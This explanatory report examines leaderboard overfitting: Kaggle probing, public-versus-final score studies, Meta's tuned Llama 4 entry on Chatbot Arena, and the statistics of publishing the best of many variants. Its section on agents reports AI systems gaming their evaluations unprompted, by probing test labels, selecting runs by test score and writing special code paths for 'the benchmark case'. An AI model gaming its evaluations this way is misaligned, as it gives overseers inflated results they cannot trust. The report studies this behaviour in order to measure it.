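Probing can also win a contest. Kaggle's Don't Overfit II gave competitors 300 variables and very little training data. In AI Insight Solutions' *dont overfit ii my first place solution*, the winner describes submitting each variable on its own as if it were a set of predictions. Each submission's public AUC measured how closely that variable followed the hidden labels. The winner subtracted 0.5, the score for random guessing, to get each variable's weight. This in effect used the public leaderboard as extra training data, and the weights held up on the final part because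 they described the task rather than individual items.

### Public and final scores in 120 contests

Few competitors go to such lengths. Roelofs and colleagues studied the effect of ordinary repeated submission by comparing public and final scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline. All were classification contests, of which 34 used accuracy, 40 used AUC and 46 used log-loss or a ranking measure. The LANL contest would not have qualified because it asked competitors to predict a number of seconds, not a class.

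They first plotted the final score of every submission against its public score. If competitors were mainly learning the quirks of the public part of the test set, public scores would keep rising while final scores levelled off. In 33 of the 34 accuracy contests, the two scores rose together and stayed nearly equal. The exception was a robot surface-detection contest, whose organisers confirmed that the two parts of the test set were not comparable random samples.

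The best public scores are the most likely to be inflated, so Roelofs and colleagues also analyzed the top 10% of submissions separately. Of the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, two still showed hardly any gap between public and final scores. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, public scores were about one percentage point higher than final scores. In the speech-recognition contest, final scores were about one percentage point higher than public scores, despite the small public part of the test set and 24,263 submissions.

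A gap of one point may still be more than luck. To test this, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the same test set would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If only chance were at work, these probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in most cases too many were small. Small probabilities were most common among the top 10% of submissions, less common among all submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as one would expect if competitors were adapting to the public part of the test set.

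This is evidence of some adaptation, but it is easy to overstate. The insurance contest had 198,856 test items, and at an accuracy of 55% the standard error of the gap between the two parts of the test set is only about a quarter of a point. A one-point gap is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but it makes little difference to how good a model appears. Also, all the submissions share one division of the test set, and many use the same software, so one unlucky division can produce a cluster of small probabilities. The calculation ignores this because it treats submissions as if Kaggle had divided the test set afresh for each one.

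In most contests, the average difference between public and final accuracy across all submissions was within two points, and public scores did not tend to be higher than final ones. Five contests had larger gaps, and all five had an obvious defect. One was the robot contest. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had too few items: one had 90 public items, one had 209 final items, and one had 100 final items. In these five contests, the gap was smaller among the very best submissions, whereas overfitting should have made it larger.

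For the other metrics, Kaggle's data did not allow the same calculation of chance, but the plots looked similar. A few contests again stood out. Roelofs and colleagues found possible reasons in Kaggle's data descriptions and forums, such as test data that was not divided at random or a second stage with a different test set.

Kaggle users often discuss "shake-ups", in which teams change places when the final leaderboard appears. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks, because small random differences can reorder teams that are nearly tied. In the LANL contest, for example, the teams in second to fifth place had final errors about 0.001 apart.

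The study averages over thousands of submissions, so its results would hardly change if one team probed the leaderboard, even if that team came first. Its data also end in 2019. By July 2026, Kaggle's public archive contained 18.7 million submissions to 11,930 competitions, according to *Stranded Credentials* (2026). Still, the study shows fairly clearly that when test sets were large and random, most of the improvement ordinary competitors saw on the public leaderboard was real.

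### Why practice was milder than the worst case

The largest of the accuracy contests, on predicting voting, had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public items. On a yes-or-no test of that size, a majority vote of 35,247 random files would score about 58% by the √(k/n) rule. In many contests, real competitors made nearly as many submissions as there were public items, and their public scores remained reliable.

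Part of the reason is the size of the test sets. Chance differences in score are tiny on a quarter of a million items, so competitors gain little by selecting their luckiest submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, though they say a reliable recommendation would need broader investigation. A participant in a Zindi contest warned in *Potentially serious problem with the competition* (2023) that its test set had only 90 items. With about 30% of them public, a competitor could have worked out every public label within 300 submissions. Another participant replied that this would not matter much, because the final scoring used a different part of the test set.

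Similarity between models also limits overfitting to the test set. If two models are each right on 80% of 4,000 items and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on 32% of the items, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If the models are so similar that exactly one is right on only 4% of the items, the standard error falls to 0.3 points. A hundred variations on one model therefore offer far fewer chances of a lucky score than a hundred unrelated models would. *Model similarity mitigates test set overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) argues that the models in realistic work tend to make very similar predictions. It proves that the guarantee against overfitting gets stronger the more the models agree, according to a summary in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026).

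Blind guessing is also less effective when there are many classes, but this can't be the main explanation for the Kaggle results, because the 40 contests that used AUC had yes-or-no labels and their results were much like the rest.

Bertran and colleagues examine a further explanation, which is that successful methods are simple to describe. A good entry usually combines a known type of model with a handful of settings that an expert could write down in a line or two. Few methods are that short, so the competitor has in effect chosen from a limited menu. Suppose the choice is among M possible models and the test has n items. With probability at least 1 − δ, no model on the menu has a gap between test accuracy and true accuracy larger than

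√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

With 5,000 items and δ at 5%, the gap is at most 4.2 percentage points if the competitor chooses from a million possible models, and at most 5.6 if they choose from a trillion. But if they could end up with any pattern of answers to 5,000 yes-or-no questions, the number of possible models, M, is 2^5000 and the limit rises to 59 points, which is too loose to be useful. Label-extraction attacks fall into this second case because the file they produce can't be described in one line.

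This idea is hard to check with human competitors because people can't forget a test they have spent months on. Bertran and colleagues instead used AI agents (language models that write and run code on their own), which can start afresh. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus trained models on eight datasets, from census records to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For up to several hundred rounds, it saw each attempt's score on a validation set but never the items in that set. The researchers held back a third set of data until the end, like the final part of a Kaggle test.

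On all eight datasets, scores on the validation set and the untouched set stayed close. Another Claude instance then summarized the agent's method at each new best score in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent, given only this summary and the training data, came within 5% of the original result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. Such a short summary could hardly have included the peculiarities of the validation set, so the methods depended little on them.

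The researchers also ran the experiment without numerical scores, telling the agent only whether each model had beaten its previous best. The agent did as well as it had with scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, the gap between validation accuracy and accuracy on untouched data was never more than 1.9 points.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether the same agents could overfit by giving them the labelled validation items and telling them to maximise the validation score "at all costs". For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels to make memorising more rewarding. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, often because the agent had trained on the validation items. In all 38 cases, a fresh agent given a short note failed to reproduce the advantage.

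The experiment supports the explanation for agents that receive only scores and a neutral instruction to "let the metric decide". It used one family of models and validation sets of at least 5,000 items, and the agents may have seen some of these well-known datasets in training.

### Agents that went after the score

Agents make repeated submission easier because they don't get bored and can work around the clock. Some tests require it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reproduces instructions that tell agents to run the official scoring program "early and often" and to keep improving their score until time runs out. The 2026 studies of agents each cover a few tasks, and none surveys public and final scores across many contests, as Roelofs and colleagues did.

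*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment in which the agents saw only scores, as in the neutral runs of Bertran and colleagues, but behaved less innocently. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. A method scored 0 if the strong model was no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it was as good as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work.

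The test labels were on a remote server, and the agents could request a score as often as they liked. For yes-or-no tasks, they discovered the cat-and-dog competitor's method on their own and used it on the five test items they were least sure of. In an extreme case, an agent also trained the same model many times from different random starting points, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. It repeated this for several rounds, so the effect of selecting by luck compounded.

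None of the researchers had predicted this behaviour. Limiting submissions stopped it only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and behaved the same way.

Wen and colleagues do not say how much these tricks added to the 0.97. Five correct labels would barely change the score on a large test, but the repeated selection could have raised it more. Whether the methods work has to be judged on other data. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a larger Claude model with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

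The agents in *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) received 600 training examples and 200 public test examples, all with labels, while 200 more examples stayed hidden. For up to ten rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents that exploited the public score mostly copied the public labels into their predictions or trained on them, neither of which Kaggle competitors can do. The same review cites a finding from SpecBench, a test of long programming tasks, that the gap between visible and hidden test scores grows with the size of the task.

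The clearest figures come from *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026). Gallego had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write fast programs for graphics processors, covering 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a model proposed a new version of its program, the software measured that version's speed on a few settings, and the new version replaced the old one only if it scored better. At the end, Gallego measured the surviving program once on a setting not used in the search.

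In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured settings. In 16 of those (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the unseen setting. Two were harmless, because the hardware was already at its limit there. In nine, the model had tuned the program to the measured settings and neglected the others. For example, Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast route for what it called "the benchmark case", which made the program eight times faster on that case but 10% slower than the original on the unseen setting. In three more, the model chose a strategy that suited only the measured data, and in the last two, the program gave wrong answers on the unseen setting.

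Nobody had asked the models to game the test. The 30% isn't comparable to the one-point gaps on Kaggle. The two parts of a Kaggle test set are usually random samples of the same data, whereas Gallego's unseen setting was deliberately different, and a program could read which setting it was running on. Even a model that never saw a score might have tuned its program to the settings it knew about.

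The instructions for three of the tasks accidentally disclosed the unseen setting. Four of the winning programs contained a special code path for it and passed the final check, so they count among the successes. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran these tasks, all four special code paths disappeared. One program that had been 2.3 times as fast as the original on the unseen setting was now a third slower.

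## What did AI developers test privately on Chatbot Arena?

Gallego's language models tuned their programs to the settings they expected the test to use. A developer can similarly tune a chatbot to Chatbot Arena by learning what its voters like. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of a new model tuned for these voters, but released a different version to the public. This drew attention to how many models companies were testing on the Arena without publishing the results.

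### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On the first weekend of April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model. That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Slashdot's *Meta Got Caught Gaming AI Benchmarks* noted.

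Testers soon found that Maverick performed quite differently outside the Arena, even with the standing instructions that Meta recommended, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Arena model, which the announcement had called "experimental", was a special version "optimized for conversationality", and Meta had released a different one.

The Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the questions, answers and votes. The version's answers tended to be long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, the Arena said that Meta had misread the Arena's policy and should have made it clearer that it had tuned this version to appeal to human voters. The Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

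A fall of thirty places is too large for the winner's curse to be the main explanation, although The Decoder pointed out that the scores of neighbouring models often differ only marginally. Voters preferred the experimental version, and its score may well have been fair. But readers naturally took it as the score of the model they could download, which was a different one.

Presentation accounts for some of the preference. The Arena has a style control setting that adjusts the ratings for the length and formatting of answers. With it on, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. That is still far above 32nd, so either voters also liked other things about it, or the adjustment missed part of its style.

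The released version was a respectable model by other measures. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks models by an index that combines many benchmarks. Its *Llama 4 Maverick* places the released version 15th of the 101 models listed at the time of its release.

In Meta's partial defence, the Arena did not expressly forbid customised models, and Meta had entered this one under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* observed. But readers were not told that the result did not apply to the free version. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. Setup problems could explain some complaints from other platforms, but not why Meta had entered a different model on the Arena.

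The Arena shares some responsibility. Its policy at the time limited the leaderboard to publicly available models (LMSYS, 2024). If only Meta had access to the experimental version, the Arena should not have listed it.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun was referring to benchmark results in general, not the Arena tests specifically. He may not have known the details at first hand, because he had also said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

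### Asking anonymous models who they are

The experimental Maverick had a public score, but developers had also tested models without publishing a score. Singh and colleagues carried out an audit to find out how many, and published it as *The Leaderboard Illusion* at the end of April 2025. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The Arena shows the names of both models after each vote, using code names such as "kronus" or "goblin" for unreleased models. Anyone who votes often enough can therefore collect code names, but it is difficult to find out who made the models.

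Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran a script that opened the Arena in a web browser and asked each pair of models "Who are you?", sometimes adding that they should give only their name and who had trained them. The script then asked a question so easy that both answers should be equally good, such as what the capital of England is, voted for a tie, and recorded the models' names and answers. If a model with a code name consistently answered that it was Llama and that Meta had trained it, the researchers counted it as Meta's. The Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script's votes should not have affected the ranking.

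The script collected 5,864 battles on the main leaderboard and about 500 more on the vision leaderboard, which ranks models that can interpret images. Leaving out the Arena's own experimental models, it found these private models:

| Developer | Main leaderboard | Additional models on the vision leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
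| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each | 0 |
| Unidentified | 14 | 0 |

Meta privately tested 43 models in total. The 27 on the main leaderboard all appeared in March, just before the Llama 4 release. Nearly all of the models Google tested privately were versions of Gemini, its main family of models.

Some of these identifications are much firmer than others. Answers from "kronus" named Meta 73 times, and answers from "enigma" named Google 220 times. But for seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta, "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", only one to four answers each named Meta, and for two of them only one did. Without these seven, Meta would still have 20 models on the main leaderboard, twice as many as Google. With all 27, Meta would stay ahead even if all 14 unidentified models were Google's.

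A model's answer about which company made it can also be wrong. Some of the Arena's own experimental models identified themselves as OpenAI's or Google's because they were routers, which pass each question to another model. Anyone can build on Meta's released Llama models, so a model that identifies itself as Llama may be another organisation's adaptation. The Allen Institute for AI had two such models on the public leaderboard during the audit. Singh and colleagues published the code names with sample answers and invited developers to correct mistakes. In its reply, LMArena disputed many of the paper's claims, but not the count for Meta.

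The audit probably missed some models. It did not cover the Arena's other specialised leaderboards, such as those for programming. Singh and colleagues say they collected about 150 battles a day, and at that rate 5,864 battles would take only 39 days, less than half of the three-month period. Even while running, the script could miss a model that the Arena rarely showed. If a model took part in one battle in 500, a week's sample of 1,050 battles would include about two of its battles on average, with a one-in-eight chance of including none.

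The audit also coincided with Meta's preparations for a major release, so it may have covered Meta's busiest period and a quiet one for other developers, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. For earlier months they have only indirect evidence. In November 2024, for example, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model regained first place for the company on the 21st. They argue that Google could hardly have produced two leading models in a week unless it was testing several at once. This is plausible, but Google could also have planned two releases close together.

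The audit's main limitation is that it could not reveal the private scores. In the abstract of the conference version, Singh and colleagues write that one provider, Meta, tested 27 private variants before making one model public, which ranked second. They don't know whether Meta chose that model because it had the highest score of the 27 or for some other reason. The code names also don't show how many of the variants were versions of Maverick rather than other Llama models, or whether any were identical copies. The audit is therefore good evidence that Meta had many chances to pick a favourable result, but not that it did so.

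Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere competes on the Arena, and The Logic reported that its latest model, Command A, ranked 19th at the time. The other authors came from universities and the Allen Institute, which also has models on the Arena. The paper discloses Cohere's entries and explains that the project grew out of the company's experience. In November 2024, Cohere asked the Arena why one of its models was appearing in so few battles. In the discussions that followed, it learned that some developers were privately testing several variants.

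### Which side was right about the policy

LMArena co-founder Ion Stoica told TechCrunch that the study was full of "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis". The two sides disagreed, for example, about whether the Arena had ever stated its policy on private testing. Old copies of the policy show that each side was right about a different part of it.

LMSYS publicly disclosed that it allowed private testing. A May 2024 version of its published procedure provided for anonymous tests with private results and allowed developers to withdraw a model before the test was complete. Willison (2024) quoted part of this procedure on 30 April 2024, a year before the audit appeared. A careful reader could have inferred that the leaderboard would leave out the scores of models that were never released.

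But the May 2024 version does not mention testing several variants of one model or limit their number. According to Singh and colleagues, multiple testing was still not an official policy when they carried out their audit, although the Arena had published more detailed rules in December 2024. In its reply, LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all developers could test multiple variants, as far as the system's capacity allowed. This statement then appeared in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which mentions changes due in June and July 2025. It remained in the versions from LMArena (2025), published in September, and Arena (2026).

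It is less clear whether developers had equal access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that the Arena had told only certain developers that they could test several variants. LMArena answered that any developer could submit as many models as it had capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. It also said it had always tried to honour every request within its capacity, according to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*.

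The audit's figures fit either account. Reka and StepFun, both much smaller than Google, each had a private model on the Arena, so access was not limited to the largest companies. A university laboratory may have had no unreleased models to test, or may not have known it could test them. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whom the Arena told about multiple testing and which requests it turned down. Even a rule that applies equally to everyone gives an advantage to those who know about it, and Cohere learned about multiple testing only by asking.

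The two sides also disagree about how much Cohere used private testing. LMArena says it helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models from January to the end of April 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues list six, two of them on the vision leaderboard. They say they launched these variants to measure the benefit of private testing, for example by comparing copies of one model. They also say Cohere had never tested privately before. Both totals could be right, since the audit ended in March. No public record shows which models LMArena counted.

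Whatever the exact number, the Arena did not refuse Cohere once it asked. That somewhat weakens the charge of favouritism, but other small developers may not have known they could ask. LMArena's comparison also leaves out Meta, which by the audit's count tested several times as many models as Cohere.

Another disagreement is about whether developers can choose their published score. The Arena said it designed its policy to stop developers from simply reporting their highest score, because it publishes only the score of the model they release. Willison (2025) objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that a developer could test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest, leaving the other scores unpublished. The Arena's rule stops a developer from attaching one model's score to another, as happened with Maverick, but it does not prevent selective submission.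 Willison wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores.

### Private tests also collect questions

Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. When a company runs a model on its own servers, the Arena sends visitors' prompts there, and the company can keep them. More variants take part in more battles, so the company collects more prompts. In a trial, Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

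Developers whose models run on someone else's servers get much less data. They can use the data the Arena publishes, or ask for up to 20% of the data from their own models' battles. The Arena's 2024 policy also offered early access to developers who wanted to improve their models, and samples of up to 20% of the votes on unreleased ones.

Some companies collect more data partly because they test private variants and partly because the Arena shows their models more often. On their busiest days in the audit, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of the battles, while Reka's never exceeded 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. A company with several leading models therefore collects more data, which may help it stay in the lead.

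Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. They also estimated that open models had received only 8.8%, but LMArena objected and put the correct share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement comes from the definition of "open". The researchers' figure, 8.9% in the revised paper, covers only models they class as fully open-source. Another 29.7% went to open-weight models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose makers may keep the training data and methods private. The two groups together received 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

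Old questions help developers prepare for future tests because visitors repeat them. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single questions that the Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. In an average month, about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the questions from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% if near-duplicates count. A developer with one month's questions therefore has a small part of the next month's test and a good sample of the rest.

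Recent data are more useful than old data because the mix of questions changes. Questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Unlike a company that enters a model once a year, one that always has several models on the Arena can follow such changes.

To estimate how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each copy had the same number of training examples, about 166,000 according to the reported settings, but the share from Arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%. Each copy then answered the 500 questions in ArenaHard, a test the Arena's researchers had compiled from visitors' difficult questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and chose the better one. As a check, the copies also took MMLU, a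 multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% gain in the paper's abstract. LMArena objected that this gain was on ArenaHard, not Chatbot Arena. ArenaHard is a static test of 500 questions, with answers judged by a machine instead of by human votes.

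The objection is right about what the experiment measured. Singh and colleagues defend the experiment by noting that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's human rankings. But a correlation across models that other companies built for general use may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. Such a model could come to match GPT-4o's preferences more closely than people's. By the Arena's formula, raising the win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% would add about 204 points, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that large a gain with human voters. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, since practice on similar questions usually helps.

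Part of the gain may also come from imitating other models' answers, which Arena battles include, rather than from knowing the questions. A small model can improve a good deal by imitating better ones, but a large company that already has plenty of conversations to train on might gain less. On the other hand, Singh and colleagues didn't try to find the best mixture of data, and they believe some companies have five to ten times as much Arena data as the study used.

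They interpret the flat MMLU results as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The results do show that the improvement was specific, but few people would expect training on conversations to improve a model's knowledge of academic subjects. If the Arena's questions resembled what people ask elsewhere, a model trained on them would be a better chatbot, but it is uncertain how closely they do. One published sample of 33,000 Arena conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer, and many visitors are software developers. A company that serves hospitals or banks might learn little from a model's success with these users.

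The audit also does not show that Meta, or any other company, trained a model on questions from its private tests. Singh and colleagues think developers probably use the data, because a high rank is so valuable.

### How researchers use the rankings now

The dispute made some prominent users more cautious. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that he had become "a bit suspicious" of the Arena, The Decoder reported. He suggested also looking at the rankings of OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses and individuals access to many companies' models, because its customers have practical reasons to choose well. Willison liked the idea but noted that one large customer could distort such a ranking by switching models.

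Less well-known researchers also seem to distrust leaderboards, but they still use them. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students. All eight doubted that rankings were reliable, but used them as a rough guide to narrow down their choice of models. One said that a ranking was "like a prior to somehow limit my search space". Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and seven preferred to try models themselves.

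Seven of the eight knew that companies could tailor models to a fixed set of questions, and one mentioned the Llama 4 episode. All eight still preferred leaderboards based on human votes, such as the Arena, to those based on fixed tests. They found votes on real questions easier to understand than a percentage on an academic test. Five also said someone could manipulate the votes.

The sample of eight is too small to represent researchers in general, and the interviewers recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts. Five of the eight knew little or nothing about such leaderboards before the interviewers showed everyone a short visual guide to the two types, so some of the preference for human votes may be a first impression. Rankings still affected publication for the three who worked on language processing, because reviewers expected comparisons with the leading models.

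## How much does publishing the best of many variants raise a rating?

The audit counted Meta's 27 variants but did not have their scores, so it could not show how much testing them raised Meta's rating. The two sides in the dispute ran simulations instead, and their estimates ranged from 11 rating points to more than 100, mainly because they were measuring different things. A developer who picks the best of many variants gains partly by finding a model that voters prefer and partly by luck, and only the gain from luck makes the published score wrong.

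### The expected maximum of several noisy scores

Suppose first that all N variants are equally good, so that luck is the only difference between their scores. When the errors follow a normal curve with standard error σ, the average of the highest score is

average highest score = true score + σ × e(N)

where e(N) = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and φ(x) is its density at x. The integral weights each value x by the likelihood that one variant lands there and the other N − 1 land below it.

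The higher of two scores is their average plus half the distance between them. Two independent scores are 1.13 standard errors apart on average, so the higher one is about 0.56 standard errors too high on average. For more variants, the average excess, computed numerically, is 1.54 standard errors for 10 variants, 2.00 for 27, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100. Going from 27 variants to 100 therefore adds only about half a standard error.

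An Arena score based on n votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 identical models then gains 2.00 × 6.3, or about 13 points, by luck. Fewer votes leave more room for luck:

| Identical variants tested | Gain after 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each | After 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
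| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

### Luck and real differences

Real variants differ in quality. Suppose their true scores also follow a normal curve, with a standard deviation of τ points around the family's average. The measured scores then vary more than the true ones, with a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the best measured score exceeds the family average by

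e(N) × √(τ² + σ²)

On average, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this gain is real and the rest is luck. If τ is 15 points and each variant has 3,000 votes, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(225 + 40), or 16.3. Publishing the best of 27 variants then raises the rating by about 33 points. The real fraction is 225/265, or 85%, so about 28 of the 33 points are real and 5 are luck.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Total gain of the best of 27 | Real | Luck |
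|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| 40 | 81 | 79 | 2 |

The total gain rises as the variants differ more in strength, but the part due to luck shrinks. When the variants are nearly equal, the winner is mostly the one with the luckiest votes, while a variant much stronger than the rest can win without much luck.

The 28 real points are the gain over the family's average, which is what a developer could expect from releasing a variant at random. But developers also have their own tests. If a developer's internal scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true Arena strength, picking the best of the 27 variants by those scores would gain about 15 points. Private testing on the Arena would then add only about 13 real points, plus 5 points of luck.

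### Why the estimates ranged from 11 to 100 points

Singh and colleagues ran a simulation that drew the true scores of a family of variants from a normal distribution around 1200 and kept the highest. They repeated this 100 times for every number of variants from 1 to 50 and averaged the results. As they describe it, the simulation contains no votes, so the developer always picks the variant with the highest true score and none of the gain comes from lucky votes.

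The size of the gain depends on the standard deviation they chose. LMArena objected that the choice was arbitrary and that the numbers had nothing to do with the Arena. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, made the same point and described the simulation as showing a gain of 100 points from 20 variants. The revised paper is inconsistent about this. Its main text gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while an appendix gives 50 points from 20 variants for the same graph. Dividing each gain by e(N) shows what standard deviation it implies:

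| Source of the figure | Variants | Gain in points | Standard deviation implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised paper, main text | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Operators' description of the simulation | 20 | 100 | 54 |
| Revised paper, appendix | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| Operators' own simulation | 50 | 11 | 5 |

The two figures in the revised paper cannot both be right. For any fixed standard deviation, the best of 20 variants gains about 1.2 times as much as the best of 10, so a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would mean about 121 from 20. Singh and colleagues may have rerun the simulation with a smaller standard deviation and updated only the appendix. Their NeurIPS slides give no figure for the gain in points.

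The operators used real Arena data to simulate many identical submissions. After 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, the best score was about 11 points too high. Because the submissions were identical, the whole gain was luck.

The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone raises a rating. The revised paper's appendix also calculates the gain for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, as 17.7 points. It replaces e(N) with √(2 ln N), a convenient upper limit that is too high here (2.80 instead of 2.25). The exact value gives about 14 points. Ties may explain most of the remaining difference from 11, because a tie moves a rating less than a decisive vote does. If 30% of votes were ties, the gain would be about 12 points.

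The operators also complained that the original simulation did not use the Bradley-Terry model. That matters less, because the appendix derives its standard error from that model and still gets a result close to theirs. The choice of standard deviation is a more serious problem, because neither side published evidence of how much the variants in a real family differ, and on the Arena only the developers' private scores could show it.

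Singh and colleagues call the whole gain "bias", including the part that comes from real differences. In one of their examples, the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and they put the gain from choosing the best of 50 variants at about 56 points. The exact formula gives about 47 points, 43 from real differences and 4 from luck. They correctly point out that the gain does not disappear however many votes the Arena collects, but what remains after unlimited votes is the released model's actual lead over the average of its family, not an error in its rating.

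A simulation with two developers better supports their concern about fairness. Developer A's models are weaker on average than developer B's, but A can finish ahead by testing several and publishing the best while B enters only one. For example, suppose that B's average is 20 points higher and that each developer's true scores have a standard deviation of 15. If A picks the best of 27 models after 3,000 votes each, its published score is on average 33 points above A's average and 13 points above B's.

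In this example, A's released model really is better than B's, by about 8 points on average. The ranking would therefore usually be right about the two released models, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know which company builds stronger models. B probably had an unreleased model better than both of these, but had no way to find out which one it was.

### Two experiments on the live Arena

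Singh and colleagues also tried multiple submissions on the Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that can interpret images, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

LMArena replied that it had supplied confidence intervals and the paper had left them out. It gave the scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054, with a margin of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. The intervals overlap widely. If they are 95% intervals, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 17 points, and identical models would differ by at least 17 points about one time in three.

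So the gap is ordinary noise, as LMArena said, but a developer can exploit noise by publishing only the higher score. Here, that would have gained 17 points over the lower score, or about 8 over the average of the two. The copies' wide intervals mean their scores were much less certain than scores based on 3,000 votes. With a standard error of 12 points, roughly the average for the two copies, publishing the best of 27 identical models would raise the rating by about 24 points.

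In the other experiment, two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Each version did slightly better than the other on some internal tests, and Cohere had considered both good enough to release. If their intervals were as wide as the smaller model's, a 38-point gap would arise by luck only about 3% of the time, so the versions probably differed in their appeal to voters. Singh and colleagues describe the scores as "the extreme ends" of those the two models obtained. If this means that they chose the moment when the gap was widest, the gap is itself a selected result.

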